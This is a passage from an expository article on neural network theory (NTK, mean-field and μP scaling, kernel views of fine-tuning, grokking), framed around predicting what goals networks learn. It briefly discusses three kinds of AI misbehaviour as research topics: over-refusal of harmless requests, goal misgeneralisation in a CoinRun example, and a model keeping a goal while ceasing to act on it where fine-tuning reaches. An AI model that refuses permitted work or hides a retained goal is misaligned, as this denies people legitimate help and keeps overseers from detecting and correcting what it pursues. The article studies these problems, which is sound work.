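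The character test is a less direct check, because the output layer carries over from the practice phase and the no-transfer theorem does not cover that case. The NTK limit did learn something on this test, but it scored almost 19 points lower than a linear feature-learning network, even though the kernel in the table came from a nonlinear network.

Yang and Hu also studied a broad family of rules for scaling the starting weights and learning rates with width. They proved that if a rule gives a stable limit in which the network learns at all, the network in that limit either learns features or follows a fixed kernel, but not both. The default scaling in the software library PyTorch gives a kernel limit when the learning rate is low enough to keep training stable. The theorem applies in the limit of infinite width, with a training time that does not grow with width. Finite networks with the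 default scaling do learn features, and corrections for finite width capture part of this learning.

### A goal without a representation

A network in the NTK limit still behaves in some way, and one can still ask which goal best fits its behaviour. The coin and the wall of CoinRun make a simple example. Let c measure how close the agent is to the coin and w how close it is to the end wall, and suppose that a network learns to score positions with the kernel

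K = c c′ + 9 w w′

The wall might count for more because it fills more of the screen and so affects more of the network's weights. In training the coin always sits by the wall, so c and w are always equal, and the correct score equals both. The formula for the final function then gives

f = 0.1 c + 0.9 w

This fits every training example perfectly. When the coin and the wall are in different places, an agent that moves towards high scores will run past the coin to the wall. Counting weight settings, as in the previous section, split the response evenly between two such inputs. The kernel splits it unevenly because it accounts for the architecture.

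In this model, a few training levels with the coin away from the wall would add an eigenvector that separates the coin from the wall, with a small eigenvalue if such levels are rare. The network would then go for the wall first and learn to go for the coin only late in training.

The real CoinRun agents learned from rewards, and their features changed during training, so this is only an illustration. But it shows that a kernel theory can predict goal misgeneralisation in the behavioural sense. The predicted goal depends on the training data and on a measure of similarity that the architecture fixes before training. In a network that learns features, training also changes which situations count as similar, so a forecast based on the initial kernel may be wrong.

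### Fine-tuning a network that already has features

Companies do most of their alignment training on models already pretrained on text. One can compute the kernel from gradients at the pretrained weights instead of random ones, and it then measures similarity between inputs using the features the model has learned. If fine-tuning moves the weights only slightly, this kernel should predict its results. Yang and Hu's theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns networks whose pretraining was itself lazy.

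In *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Malladi, Wettig and colleagues (2022) tested how closely the kernel matches real fine-tuning on RoBERTa-base, a language model trained to fill in missing words. They used 14 tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, with 16 or 64 training examples per category. The kernel consistently came close to fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks. For film reviews with 16 examples per category, the kernel scored 88.3% and fine-tuning scored 89.0%. For sorting questions by type, the kernel scored 56.0% and fine-tuning scored 80.3%.

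A kernel can solve a task without describing how fine-tuning solves it, so Malladi and colleagues also checked whether the model stayed nearly linear and the kernel nearly fixed. Both conditions held on 8 of the 14 tasks. Their hand-set thresholds were generous. For example, they counted fine-tuning as linear if the linear approximation achieved at least half of fine-tuning's improvement.

"A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning" attributes the kernel's successes to the pretrained model already being nearly able to do the tasks when a prompt turned them into filling in a blank, such as completing "It was" with "great" or "terrible" after a review. The wider the pretrained model, the smaller its remaining error should be, and the less its weights need to move. The paper proves that fine-tuning becomes lazy in the infinite-width limit if that error vanishes. The evidence mostly fits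 this explanation, since on tasks where the kernel trailed fine-tuning by 3 points with prompts, it trailed by up to 16 without them. The kernel also did badly at sorting questions, where the prompt was only a colon.

Later results on larger models are mixed. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) reports that a language model's kernel changes during fine-tuning but its directions stay very stable, so fine-tuning mainly amplifies features the model already has. If the kernel only scales as a whole, the errors still decay along the same eigenvectors, but at a different speed. Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland found something similar but weaker. According to *Why Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Enables MLLMs Preserve Prior Knowledge Better* (2025), they confirmed that the relative influence of one training example on other inputs stays roughly stable.

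Fine-tuning is not always linear, but *Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that engineers can keep it linear by penalising movement away from the pretrained model. This is useful for making fine-tuning predictable, but it is weak evidence about fine-tuning without the penalty. Whether a kernel can describe training also depends on the optimiser. Malladi and colleagues derived a kernel for the early stage of training with Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, but they cite a proof that no kernel describes Adam's later stages in general when each step uses a large batch of data.

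Many recent papers recompute the kernel as training proceeds instead of assuming it stays fixed. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) applies the kernel to training by reward and notes that it may change during training. The equation for a single step holds even if the kernel changes, so the success of such analyses does not show that fine-tuning is lazy.

They can still explain side effects. Ren and Sutherland used the one-step equation to study DPO, a method that trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They described a "squeezing effect", in which lowering the probability of an already improbable answer moves most of the freed probability to the answer that was already the most probable. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the equation to over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, though the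 paper simplifies the problem by analysing only the first token (a word or piece of a word) of the reply. The two-input example above shows the same effect if an output of 1 means refusing and the inputs are a harmful request and a harmless lookalike. At time 5, the model is almost as inclined to refuse the harmless request as the harmful one.

A neural tangent kernel computed from a pretrained model might predict how a short round of fine-tuning changes the model's behaviour, including on requests outside the fine-tuning data. But it would rely on features measured in the pretrained model and would not explain how pretraining produced them. If one of those features was part of a represented goal, the kernel could predict that the model will act on the goal less often after fine-tuning. That prediction would not distinguish a model that had lost the goal from one that had kept it but stopped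 acting on it in situations like those in the fine-tuning data.

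## How do wide networks learn features in the mean-field and maximal-update limits?

The mean-field limit divides a network's output by its width n, instead of by √n as in the NTK limit. Every neuron then changes substantially during training, and the network learns features. The equations are harder to solve than those of the NTK limit, but they describe how training builds a hidden representation, a process a network needs to acquire a represented goal.

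### Dividing by the width

The network with one hidden layer becomes

f(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ vᵢ φ(uᵢ · x)

The gradient for each neuron's weights now contains a factor of 1/n, so theorists multiply the learning rate by n to compensate. After a training example with correct answer y, the outgoing weight of neuron i changes by

Δvᵢ = η (y − f(x)) φ(uᵢ · x)

and the incoming weights uᵢ follow a similar rule. Neither rule contains n, so a weight moves as far in a network of a million neurons as in one of a thousand.

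In the NTK limit, a network of 10,000 neurons could change its output by 1 while each neuron's signal changed by only about 1%. In the mean-field scaling, each neuron adds only a ten-thousandth of its signal to the output, so the output can change by 1 only if a typical neuron's signal changes by about 1, which is as large as the original signal. Taking bigger steps in the NTK scaling would not have the same effect, because if all 10,000 signals changed by 1 in a helpful direction, the output would change by 100 and training would become unstable.

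The mean-field scaling also makes the untrained network's output tiny, because random contributions mostly cancel and the factor 1/n shrinks what is left. Yang and Hu proved that, in the family of scalings they studied, any network that learns features must have an initial output that goes to zero as width goes to infinity.

### A cloud of neurons

Reordering the neurons of a hidden layer, along with their weights, does not change the output. One can therefore forget which neuron is which and record only how many neurons have weights of each kind, a step that *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025) treats as the key to the theory. Let θ stand for all the weights of one neuron, σ(x; θ) for its contribution vφ(u · x), and ρ(θ) for the distribution of neurons over possible weights. The network is then an average:

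f(x) = ∫ σ(x; θ) ρ(θ) dθ

Mei, Montanari and Nguyen (2018), in *A Mean Field View of the Landscape of Two-Layer Neural Networks*, proved that SGD moves this distribution in a predictable way when the network is wide and the steps are small. In a suitable unit of time, their equation is

∂ρ/∂t = ∇ · (ρ ∇Ψ), where Ψ(θ) = −E[(y − f(x)) σ(x; θ)]

E is the average over the data. Each neuron moves downhill on Ψ, towards weights that make its signal match the network's remaining error more closely. The equation for ρ adds only that neurons move continuously and never appear or vanish. Since Ψ depends on f, it changes as the neurons move.

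Chizat and Bach, Rotskoff and Vanden-Eijnden, and Sirignano and Spiliopoulos, working as three other groups, derived this limit at about the same time. Mei and colleagues also tested it on a network of 800 neurons trained to tell apart two clouds of points in 40 dimensions with the same centre but different spreads. Both clouds look the same from every direction, so the distribution of neurons depends only on the lengths of their weight vectors, which makes the equation easy to solve by computer. The solution closely matched the lengths in the real network throughout training. Mei and colleagues stress that this test case is not realistic, and they assume that training uses each data point only once.

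As a function of ρ, the loss is convex, or bowl-shaped, so it has no false minima. Training may still not reach the bottom, which Mei and colleagues explain by comparing the neurons to gas particles. Gas particles cannot jump, so if the neurons sit in two separate regions, the share in each stays the same while the regions remain apart, even if a different split would give a lower loss. Adding random noise to every step lets the neurons spread out. Mei and colleagues proved that, with noise and weight decay, the distribution generally settles at the minimum of a free energy, which combines the loss, a penalty on large weights and an entropy. This entropy measures how widely the neurons of a single network are spread, unlike Gardner's, which counted whole networks that fit the data. The number of steps needed to reach the minimum does not depend on the width.

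### Self-consistency

The landscape Ψ depends on the other neurons only through f, the output of the whole network. *Towards a Mathematical Understanding of Neural Network-Based Machine Learning* (2020) explains that physicists use the term "mean field" when particles affect each other only through something to which they all contribute about equally. Removing one neuron from a wide network changes f by only about 1/n, so one can treat f as a fixed background when working out what that neuron will do.

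In *Mean field sequence*, Dmitry Vaintrob and Lauren Greenspan (2026) compare a neuron to a neighbourhood bakery. The economy affects the bakery and is made up of businesses like it, but closing one bakery hardly changes the economy. Similarly, the neurons in a wide network together make up a background that determines, at least statistically, how each neuron behaves. A solution must be self-consistent, so the neurons responding to the background must add up to that same background. This condition is often enough to determine the solution.

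Vaintrob and Greenspan tested the idea on a network with two inputs and one wide hidden layer. After training, its neurons' incoming weights formed a clover leaf when plotted. They then froze this network as the background and trained 2,048 new neurons, each on its own, to reduce the error the background left. Together, the new neurons' weights formed the same clover leaf, and a network built from them had a very similar loss. When the background was closer to the NTK kind, the new neurons did not reproduce it, so the match depends on the background. The evidence is mainly plots from one small problem, and it covers the end of training, not the path to it.

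Self-consistency works when each part responds to the sum of very many others. It can fail when a part responds mainly to a few neighbours, as in a two-dimensional grid of magnetic spins. Fully connected layers are good candidates for the mean-field approach because each neuron receives input from every neuron in the previous layer.

### Scaling rules for deep networks

For several years the mean-field theory of training covered only networks with one hidden layer. It was unclear how to extend it, according to *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, a 2026 blog post by a former sceptic of the field. A separate group at Google Brain had studied how signals travel through deep networks with random weights, before training. Greg Yang built on that work in a series of papers called Tensor Programs, which includes the paper with Hu.

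Deep networks are harder because a middle layer has n × n weights. With 10,000 neurons per layer, each weight starts at a size of about 0.01. A neuron adds up 10,000 incoming signals with random signs, which mostly cancel and leave a total of about 1. Changes made by training do not cancel, because gradient descent aligns them with the signals. If each weight changes by just 0.0001, the total also changes by about 1. An individual weight may therefore hardly move even when its layer learns a great deal. The change in each neuron's signal should stay constant as the width grows.

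Among the scaling rules they studied, Yang and Hu found exactly one that is stable and lets every layer, including the output layer, change as much as possible. They called it the maximal-update parametrisation, or μP. With one hidden layer it is equivalent to the mean-field scaling. The table compares it with the NTK scaling, leaving out constants that do not depend on the width:

| | NTK scaling | μP |
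|---|---|---|
| Starting size of input weights | 1 | 1 |
| Starting size of middle weights | 1/√n | 1/√n |
| Starting size of output weights | 1/√n | 1/n |
| Learning rate for input weights | 1 | n |
| Learning rate for middle weights | 1/n | 1 |
| Learning rate for output weights | 1/n | 1/n |
| Change in hidden signals during training | 1/√n | 1 |

The two rules start from the same hidden layers. μP makes the output weights smaller and raises the learning rate of every layer below them by a factor of n. Both changes are necessary. Yang and Hu show that if one only shrinks the output weights and leaves the first layer's learning rate unchanged, the middle layers learn but the first layer barely changes.

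Yang and Hu calculate what happens in the limit by writing all of training as a sequence of three kinds of operations: multiplying by a random matrix, applying a function to each neuron's signal, and averaging over neurons. Their central theorem is that, at any point in the sequence, the neurons of a wide layer behave like independent draws from one distribution. The theorem also gives rules for updating this distribution after each operation. The main difficulty is that training sends signals forward and errors back through the same matrix, so the two become correlated. The rules include an extra term to account for this correlation.

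This method is rigorous and applies to almost any architecture, but the number of terms in the calculation roughly doubles with every training step, even with simple nonlinearities. Yang and Hu could therefore compare nonlinear networks of width 1,024 and 4,096 with the exact limit for only a few steps. The agreement was good and improved with width.

### Why the best learning rate stays put

Under the standard scaling, a step of fixed size has a bigger effect in a wider network, because the step aligns the hidden signals with the output weights and the output adds up more of these aligned terms. Yang and Hu showed that the largest usable learning rate is therefore inversely proportional to width. Under μP, a step changes the hidden signals and the output by the same amount at any width, so the largest usable learning rate stays constant. They confirmed both predictions on networks trained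 to classify CIFAR-10 images.

A similar argument applies to the best learning rate, as distinct from the largest usable one. Under μP, as networks get wider, their training curves approach a single limiting curve for each learning rate. If one learning rate gives the best limiting curve, it should also be close to the best for any network wide enough to be near the limit. Simon and colleagues reproduce an experiment on transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, in which the best learning rate fell with width under standard scaling but hardly changed under μP. Companies can therefore tune a small model and reuse its settings on a large one.

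This argument does not establish how wide a network must be for the result to hold. The proof fixes the length of training while the width grows, but engineers train real networks on far more examples than there are neurons per layer. Simon and colleagues therefore conclude that the theory does not fully explain why the method works so well. They cite recent evidence that the best settings depend mainly on a few statistics of the network that change little beyond modest widths.

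### Predicting the hidden representations

*Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks* (Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2022) gives a way to calculate the feature-learning limit with less computation. It adapts dynamical mean-field theory, a method physicists developed for systems with many randomly interacting parts. The calculation requires the depth, the nonlinearity, the loss, the correct answers, the similarities between the inputs, and a number γ₀ that sets how strongly the network learns features. The network's output is divided by γ₀n, where n is the width, so the neurons have to change more when γ₀ is larger. At γ₀ = 0, the theory reduces to the NTK.

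Its order parameters are two correlation functions for each hidden layer. The feature kernel compares the layer's signals for input x at time t with its signals for input x′ at time s:

Φ(x, t; x′, s) = (1/n) Σᵢ φ(hᵢ(x, t)) φ(hᵢ(x′, s))

where hᵢ is the summed input to neuron i. The gradient kernel G does the same for the error signals that travel backwards. Multiplying the two kernels layer by layer and adding up the results gives the NTK at each moment, and with it the network's outputs.

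For one hidden layer, a neuron's summed input follows the equation

h(x, t) = u(x) + γ₀ ∫₀ᵗ Σ_α Δ_α(s) C(x, x_α) g(x_α, s) ds

Here u(x) is the neuron's random starting value, the sum runs over the training examples, Δ_α is the network's error on example α, C measures how similar two inputs are, and g is the neuron's backward signal. The neuron's value thus has a random part and a learned part that grows with γ₀. To solve the equations, one guesses the kernels, simulates many independent neurons using those kernels, averages over the neurons to get new kernels, and repeats until the kernels stop changing. This is the same self-consistency loop as before, applied to the whole course of training.

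Bordelon and Pehlevan compared the result with networks of three hidden layers trained on 10 images from CIFAR-10. At a width of 2,500, the theory matched the spread of the neurons' signals before and after training, and the kernels of every layer. The kernels matched almost perfectly from a width of about 500. In deep linear networks with 100 training examples, the full theory remained accurate when feature learning was strong, but simpler approximations failed. Bordelon and Pehlevan also trained image networks of two widths to tell boats from planes. Networks with the same γ₀ learned in nearly the same way, as the theory implies, but Bordelon and Pehlevan did not calculate the learning curves from the theory for this harder task.

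The theory has an exact solution for a linear network with one hidden layer whose training inputs are all unrelated to one another. Suppose there are four inputs, with correct answers ½, ½, −½ and −½. The formulas of Bordelon and Pehlevan then give these values:

| γ₀ | Time to remove 99% of the error | Final similarity of two inputs with the same answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.30 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.80 | 0.09 |
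| 3 | 0.97 | 0.35 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two hidden representations, so 1 means they point the same way. All four networks start learning at the same speed and end with the same outputs on the training examples. In the lazy case, the hidden layer still represents the inputs as unrelated. With strong feature learning, it groups inputs that share an answer, and this grouping also speeds up training.

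These similarities alone determine what a linear probe can learn from the hidden layer. A theory that predicts them could therefore predict which information a probe will find and how much of it came from training, but not whether the network uses that information to choose actions.

### How earlier training changes a goal

In the coin-and-wall model, a network with a fixed kernel learned the score 0.1c + 0.9w, where c and w measure how close the agent is to the coin and to the wall. Feature learning alone does not correct this. If a linear mean-field network trains only on levels where the coin is by the wall, its features grow only in the direction in which c and w rise together, so it learns the same score.

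Earlier training can make a difference, however. Suppose the network first learns to score levels that contain a coin but no wall, with γ₀ = 10. By the same exact solution, this makes the coin's term in the feature kernel about ten times as large and leaves the wall's term alone. If engineers then keep the hidden layer and train a new output layer on levels where the coin is by the wall, the score becomes

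f = 0.53 c + 0.47 w

The network now gives slightly more weight to the coin than to the wall. In the NTK limit, the earlier training would have made no difference. The example is far simpler than a real agent, but it shows how a theory of feature learning could predict that two systems with the same final training data will pursue different goals in the behavioural sense.

Part of this carries over to nonlinear networks. Bordelon and Pehlevan show that, for some common nonlinearities, a wide network trained with weight decay ends up computing a kernel formula much like the one in the previous section. But this formula uses the kernel from the end of training, which includes whatever the hidden layers have learned. Predicting the network's behaviour on new inputs therefore requires predicting that kernel first.

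### Depth, attention and experts

Modern networks can grow in several directions besides width, and each direction needs its own scaling rule. Most very deep networks are residual, so each layer adds its result to a running total instead of replacing it. The total would grow without limit as layers were added, so theorists shrink each layer's contribution. With 100 layers, they can multiply each contribution by 1/100 or by 1/√100, which is 0.1. With the first rule, the signal changes smoothly from layer to layer. With the second, random contributions partly cancel, and the signal wanders like a particle in a fluid. Simon and colleagues report that transformers with these two rules reach qualitatively different solutions, and that nobody yet knows which limit matters more.

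Transformers also contain attention layers, which move information between words through several parallel units called heads. Theorists can let the number of heads, their size or the length of the text grow. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each word to a few of many small subnetworks, they can also vary the number and size of these experts and the share that is active. Work from 2025 and 2026 extends scaling rules to such models, and other recent work applies mean-field ideas to recurrent networks, which feed their signals back into themselves. Simon and colleagues say it is still unclear how the various limits interact.

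### Are real networks approximations to infinite ones?

Dynamical mean-field theory takes much less computation than the exact calculation, but its running time still grows with the cube of the number of training examples and the cube of the number of steps, so ten times as many of each would take a million times as long. Bordelon and Pehlevan note that it takes less computation than training a network only when the width is much larger than the number of examples times the number of steps. For 1,000 examples and 1,000 steps, that means a width far above a million. They also describe their derivation as not entirely rigorous. Because the equations contain the training data, they have to be solved again for each new data set unless the data have a simple structure.

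Vaintrob and Greenspan add that mean-field theory can handle any depth but works best for shallow networks, or for shallow mechanisms inside deep ones. They also think that for a real network, one can ask only whether the mean-field or the kernel limit better describes a particular mechanism, not which regime the network is in, because that distinction applies only to infinite networks. For example, recognising handwritten digits looks more like a kernel method, while the mean-field limit explains how small networks learn modular addition.

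Many theorists nevertheless believe that a practical network is a noisy, finite approximation to an infinite one, much as a weather model on a grid approximates the continuous atmosphere. Simon and colleagues call this the Discretization Hypothesis. It implies that finite size usually makes a network worse, and that its only benefit is to save data, time, memory or computation. Yang and Hu's word-analogy results fit this, since their networks of 1,024 neurons scored slightly below the infinite limit. But nobody has stated the hypothesis precisely or proved it. Simon and colleagues say it would be false if finite size had some general benefit that nothing else could provide.

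Even if the hypothesis is true, width may not be the only quantity that has to grow. An infinitely wide network can fit any fixed data set perfectly, so this limit does not explain how the loss falls as engineers make models larger. To explain that, theorists let the amount of data and the number of parameters grow together, and the result can depend on their ratio.

The hypothesis also limits what mean-field theory could reveal about goals. In the infinite limit, removing any single neuron leaves the output unchanged, so any mechanism for pursuing a goal would have to be spread over many neurons. If a real network's pursuit of a goal depended on a few particular neurons, the mean-field description would not capture that dependence.

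## Can such a theory derive the algorithm a network learns?

If theorists could calculate the mean-field distribution of neurons in enough detail, they could work out from it the algorithm the network uses to turn inputs into outputs. They have come closest with small networks that learn to add numbers modulo a prime, but researchers had already found the algorithm these networks use by reverse-engineering trained ones.

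### Memorising first, generalising later

Addition modulo 113 works like adding hours on a 113-hour clock, so 100 + 50 gives 37. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on 30% of the 113² = 12,769 possible sums. It soon got every training sum right but did badly on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and Alethea Power and colleagues first reported it in 2022.

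In these experiments, grokking happened only with weight decay or some other pressure towards simpler solutions. One explanation is that memorisation and a more general method compete inside the network. Memorisation is quicker to learn, but the general method produces the same answers with smaller weights, so weight decay eventually favours it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, reports that experiments confirmed two predictions of this explanation. One was "ungrokking", in which a network that has generalised goes back to memorising.

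### Addition by rotation

Nanda and colleagues found that their network turned addition into rotation. It places each number on a circle, as an angle, and adds the angles. For a frequency k, the number a gets the angle wa, where w = 2πk/P and P is the modulus. The network stores the sine and cosine of this angle and combines them with the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

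and its counterpart for the sine. It then gives every possible answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum.

Take 5 + 4 modulo 7, where the answer is 2. With k = 1, the angles are 257° and 206°. They add up to 463°, which is the same direction as 103°, the angle for 2. The scores at the three possible frequencies are:

| Answer c | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | Total |
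|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 1 or 3 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.5 |
| 0 or 4 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.5 |
| 5 or 6 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.5 |

One frequency is enough to pick the right answer here, but the margin is small and shrinks as the modulus grows. With a modulus of 113 and k = 1, the neighbouring answers score 0.998. Adding frequencies widens the margin because each frequency gives high scores to different wrong answers.

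The trained network used five of the 56 available frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues deleted those five, accuracy fell to chance, and when they deleted all the others, performance improved slightly. They also tracked the rotation mechanism through training and found that it grew steadily while accuracy on unseen sums was still low. Accuracy jumped later, as weight decay removed the memorised answers. But they could track the mechanism this way only because they had already worked out the finished algorithm.

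### Deriving the neurons

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) starts from the task and the training method instead. The network has one hidden layer, and each hidden neuron squares its summed input. Squaring is useful because (cos wa + cos wb)² contains the product 2 cos(wa) cos(wb), which equals cos(w(a + b)) + cos(w(a − b)). The algorithm needs cos(w(a + b)), and the other terms in the square cancel when many neurons with different phases (starting angles) add their outputs.

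They assumed that noisy training with weight decay settles into a Gibbs distribution. In the mean-field limit, the neurons are then independent draws from one distribution, which depends on the network's remaining error.

The waves come from the symmetry of the task. Adding 1 to either input moves the answer by 1. The patterns that keep their shape under such shifts are waves, so the calculation separates into one part for each frequency. Multiplying every number in the addition table by the same nonzero number also keeps the table correct. When the modulus is prime, this makes all the frequencies equivalent. The network's average output is therefore always a scaled-down copy of the correct answers, and one number, a, gives the fraction still missing.

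Let r be the squared strength of one frequency in a neuron's input weights, assumed equal for the two inputs. The probability of r is proportional to exp(−P·g(r)), where

g(r) = r − x r² + (γ/3) r³ and x = 2σₐ²P²a²/(Nσ⁴)

Here N is the number of neurons, σₐ² sets the size of the output weights, σ² is the noise strength, and γ is the strength of an extra penalty on large weights. The first term is the penalty from weight decay, the second is the gain from reducing the error, and the third stops the weights from growing without limit.

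The function g has a minimum at r = 0, where the neuron does not respond to this frequency. When x is large enough, g has a second minimum, where the neuron carries a wave. In units that make the last coefficient 1, the value of g at this second minimum is 0.16 at x = 1.8, 0 at x = 2 and −0.24 at x = 2.2. The most probable strength therefore jumps from 0 to 1 as x passes 2. Physicists call such a jump between separate minima a first-order phase transition, and the binary perceptron has one too.

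Only some of the neurons switch at first. As they adopt the wave, the error a shrinks, which lowers x and removes the pressure on the others to switch. The two kinds then coexist, like droplets in a vapour. For a modulus of 401 and 1,000 neurons, Rubin and colleagues calculated that this mixed phase begins when the noise σ² falls to about 0.227 and ends at about 0.175. Over that range, the error falls by 30%. Neurons at the new minimum have cosine waves with random phases as input weights. Andrey Gromov had found the same form in trained networks earlier that year.

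### What the experiments tested

Rubin and colleagues used the entire addition table, so their calculation has no data fraction and no unseen sums. Noise drives the transition, although they argue that lowering the noise acts much like adding data. Their paper therefore supports a weaker claim than the one Vaintrob and Greenspan make. Vaintrob and Greenspan present the result as a success for mean-field theory, writing that the theory predicts the fraction of the data at which the transition happens and that experiments confirmed this to extremely high precision.

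For modular addition, they solved their equations by computer and found the solution consistent with Gromov's experiments, but they did not train networks on that task. They trained 200 networks on a different task, in which a student learns a cubic function of one hidden direction. The measured distribution of weights matched the theory well, and matched it better in larger networks. These networks learned the cubic part from 3,000 examples, while a network with fixed features would have needed about 500,000. In a separate run with only 600 examples, networks of 700 neurons also showed the delayed drop in test loss typical of grokking.

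The extra penalty is another weakness. Rubin and colleagues chose its form to keep the frequencies from interacting, so the formula allows a neuron to carry several waves at once. But in networks trained in the ordinary way, each neuron usually ends up with one. They report that a more natural penalty gave similar results under a further approximation.

### Which features appear, and when

A Gibbs distribution describes the end of training but not the order of events that led there. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) works out that order for networks that start with very small weights, whose loss often falls in steps. Most neurons are dormant at first, with weights too small to affect the output. Each one slowly turns towards the direction that would best reduce the remaining error, and it grows faster the better it is aligned. When a neuron becomes large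 enough to affect the output, the loss drops and the active neurons settle into a new equilibrium. The dormant neurons then start to align with the error that is left.

Kunin and colleagues applied this to addition modulo 20, encoding each number as a mixture of three waves with strengths 10, 5 and 2.5. The theory implies that the network learns the strongest wave first and that the loss falls from 6.56 to 1.56, then to 0.31 and finally to zero. The minimum wait before each drop is inversely proportional to the cube of the wave's strength, so a wave half as strong can take eight times as long. A simulation of the theory closely followed the real training run. However, the theory covers only two-layer networks, and Kunin and colleagues have not proved that it matches gradient descent in the limit of tiny starting weights, except for a much simpler linear model.

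In the usual encoding, which gives each number its own input, all frequencies are equally strong, so this rule does not single one out. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) proved for a simplified network that each neuron comes to be dominated by the frequency that starts out largest and best aligned in phase. One could therefore predict a neuron's final frequency from its random starting weights.

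Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, with a modulus of 7 and 50 neurons. They started a real network and a simplified set of equations from the same weights. About half of the neurons developed a dominant frequency, and the equations predicted it correctly for 93% of those. Guessing among the three frequencies would be right a third of the time.

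Similar results hold for other operations that one can combine and undo, such as rotating and reflecting a triangle. Mathematicians call a collection of such operations a group, and every finite group has building blocks that play the role of frequencies. *Sequential Group Composition* (Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) proves that two-layer networks with tiny starting weights learn these blocks one at a time. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each neuron settles on a single block.

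Marchetti and colleagues also showed that a two-layer network needs a width that grows exponentially with the number of operations it has to combine. Deeper networks can combine the operations in pairs and need far fewer neurons. But Marchetti and colleagues built those deeper solutions by hand and did not derive them from training.

### Scaling arguments in place of full solutions

Exact calculations like these depend on special tasks and simple networks. Rubin, Davidovich and Ringel (2025), in *Mitigating the Curse of Detail*, work out only how the amount of data a network needs grows with its size, rather than the full distribution. They list a few patterns that each layer could follow, such as keeping its random features or having some of its neurons specialise in one feature. They then estimate how probable each combination of patterns would be in a random network. The most probable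 combination that solves the task should need the least data, so they expect it to appear.

Consider a network with two hidden layers that learns a cubic function of one direction among d inputs. If both layers keep their random features, the cost is about d³. Suppose instead that M neurons in the second hidden layer, which has N₂ neurons, specialise in that direction. Each specialised neuron costs about d, and having few of them makes the output harder to build, so the total is

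M d + N₂/M

This is smallest when M = √(N₂/d). For 100 inputs and 10,000 neurons, 10 neurons should specialise, giving a value of about 2,000 instead of 1,000,000. These figures leave out constant factors that cannot be calculated with this method, so they can be used to compare patterns but not to predict how many examples a network will need.

A third pattern, in which the first hidden layer specialises, needs about (N₁N₂d)^(1/3) training examples, where N₁ is the width of that layer. Because this number grows with N₁, the theory predicts that when the first layer is wide enough, the second will specialise instead. The experiments showed this switch. They also confirmed the prediction that the amount of data a single attention layer needs grows as the square root of the length of the text.

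### Was the answer known in advance?

These theories can derive the algorithm a network learns, at least for two-layer networks on tasks with an exact symmetry. A sceptic could reply that the theorists already knew what kind of solution to look for, since Nanda and colleagues and Gromov had published the wave solution months before Rubin and colleagues derived it. Modular addition is also unusually easy to analyse with waves. Wang and colleagues object that even some later analyses break the weights into waves from the start, which presupposes the answer.

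Vaintrob and Greenspan argue that the mean-field calculation would have produced the algorithm "for free" if nobody had found it by reverse engineering. They also stress that it gives the statistics of every neuron, which reverse engineering does not. Both points have some merit. The symmetries follow from the definition of addition, so Rubin and colleagues did not need trained weights to find the waves. Their equations also predict how strong the waves are, how many neurons carry them and at what noise level they appear, and experiments could contradict any of these predictions. But Rubin and colleagues trained no networks on modular addition, so these predictions are still largely untested.

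Symmetry also does not fully determine the algorithm. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) recounts that transformers trained on modular addition can use either of two methods, "clock" and "pizza". Both place the numbers on circles but combine them differently. Vaintrob and Greenspan note that the mean-field solution and the network of Nanda and colleagues differ in how they combine the numbers. The theory therefore derived an algorithm similar but not identical to the one that Nanda and colleagues found.

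### A test on an unknown algorithm

A stronger test would use a task whose solution nobody has yet extracted from a trained network. Theorists would publish the features and algorithm they expect before anyone trains the network and reverse-engineers it. If they are right, deleting the predicted features should make the network fail at the task, and it should still succeed with only those features left.

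Wang and colleagues came closest to deriving the algorithm a network learns. For each value of the first input, they tabulate how often each second input occurs with each answer in the training data. If all these tables share the same eigenvectors, the neurons should learn those eigenvectors. For modular addition, they are waves. Wang and colleagues then applied the method to XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and writes a 1 wherever their digits differ, so that 5 XOR 3 (101 and 011) is 110, or 6. For XOR, the method predicts patterns of +1 and −1 known as the Hadamard basis. In a network trained on the numbers 0 to 63, the neurons that grew did each concentrate on a single Hadamard pattern.

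This is a real prediction about a second task, but a fairly safe one, because XOR is a group operation like modular addition and mathematicians already knew its equivalent of waves. The evidence is also limited to patterns in the weights and accuracy on unseen examples. It doesn't include deletion experiments like those Nanda and colleagues used to show that a network relied on its waves.

No published derivation seems to have passed the stronger test. The method of Wang and colleagues needs tables with shared eigenvectors, which data such as text or video-game levels are unlikely to provide. Scaling arguments do not need a symmetry, but they can only rank patterns a theorist has listed, so they would miss an algorithm nobody had imagined.

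## In what order do networks learn concepts?

Theorists can predict what a network will learn first without knowing which algorithm it will end up with. They understand the order of learning best in deep linear networks, which have several layers of weights but no nonlinearity. Such a network can compute only what a single layer can, but it learns very differently. It learns the strongest patterns in its data first and often improves in sudden steps.

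### A case with an exact solution

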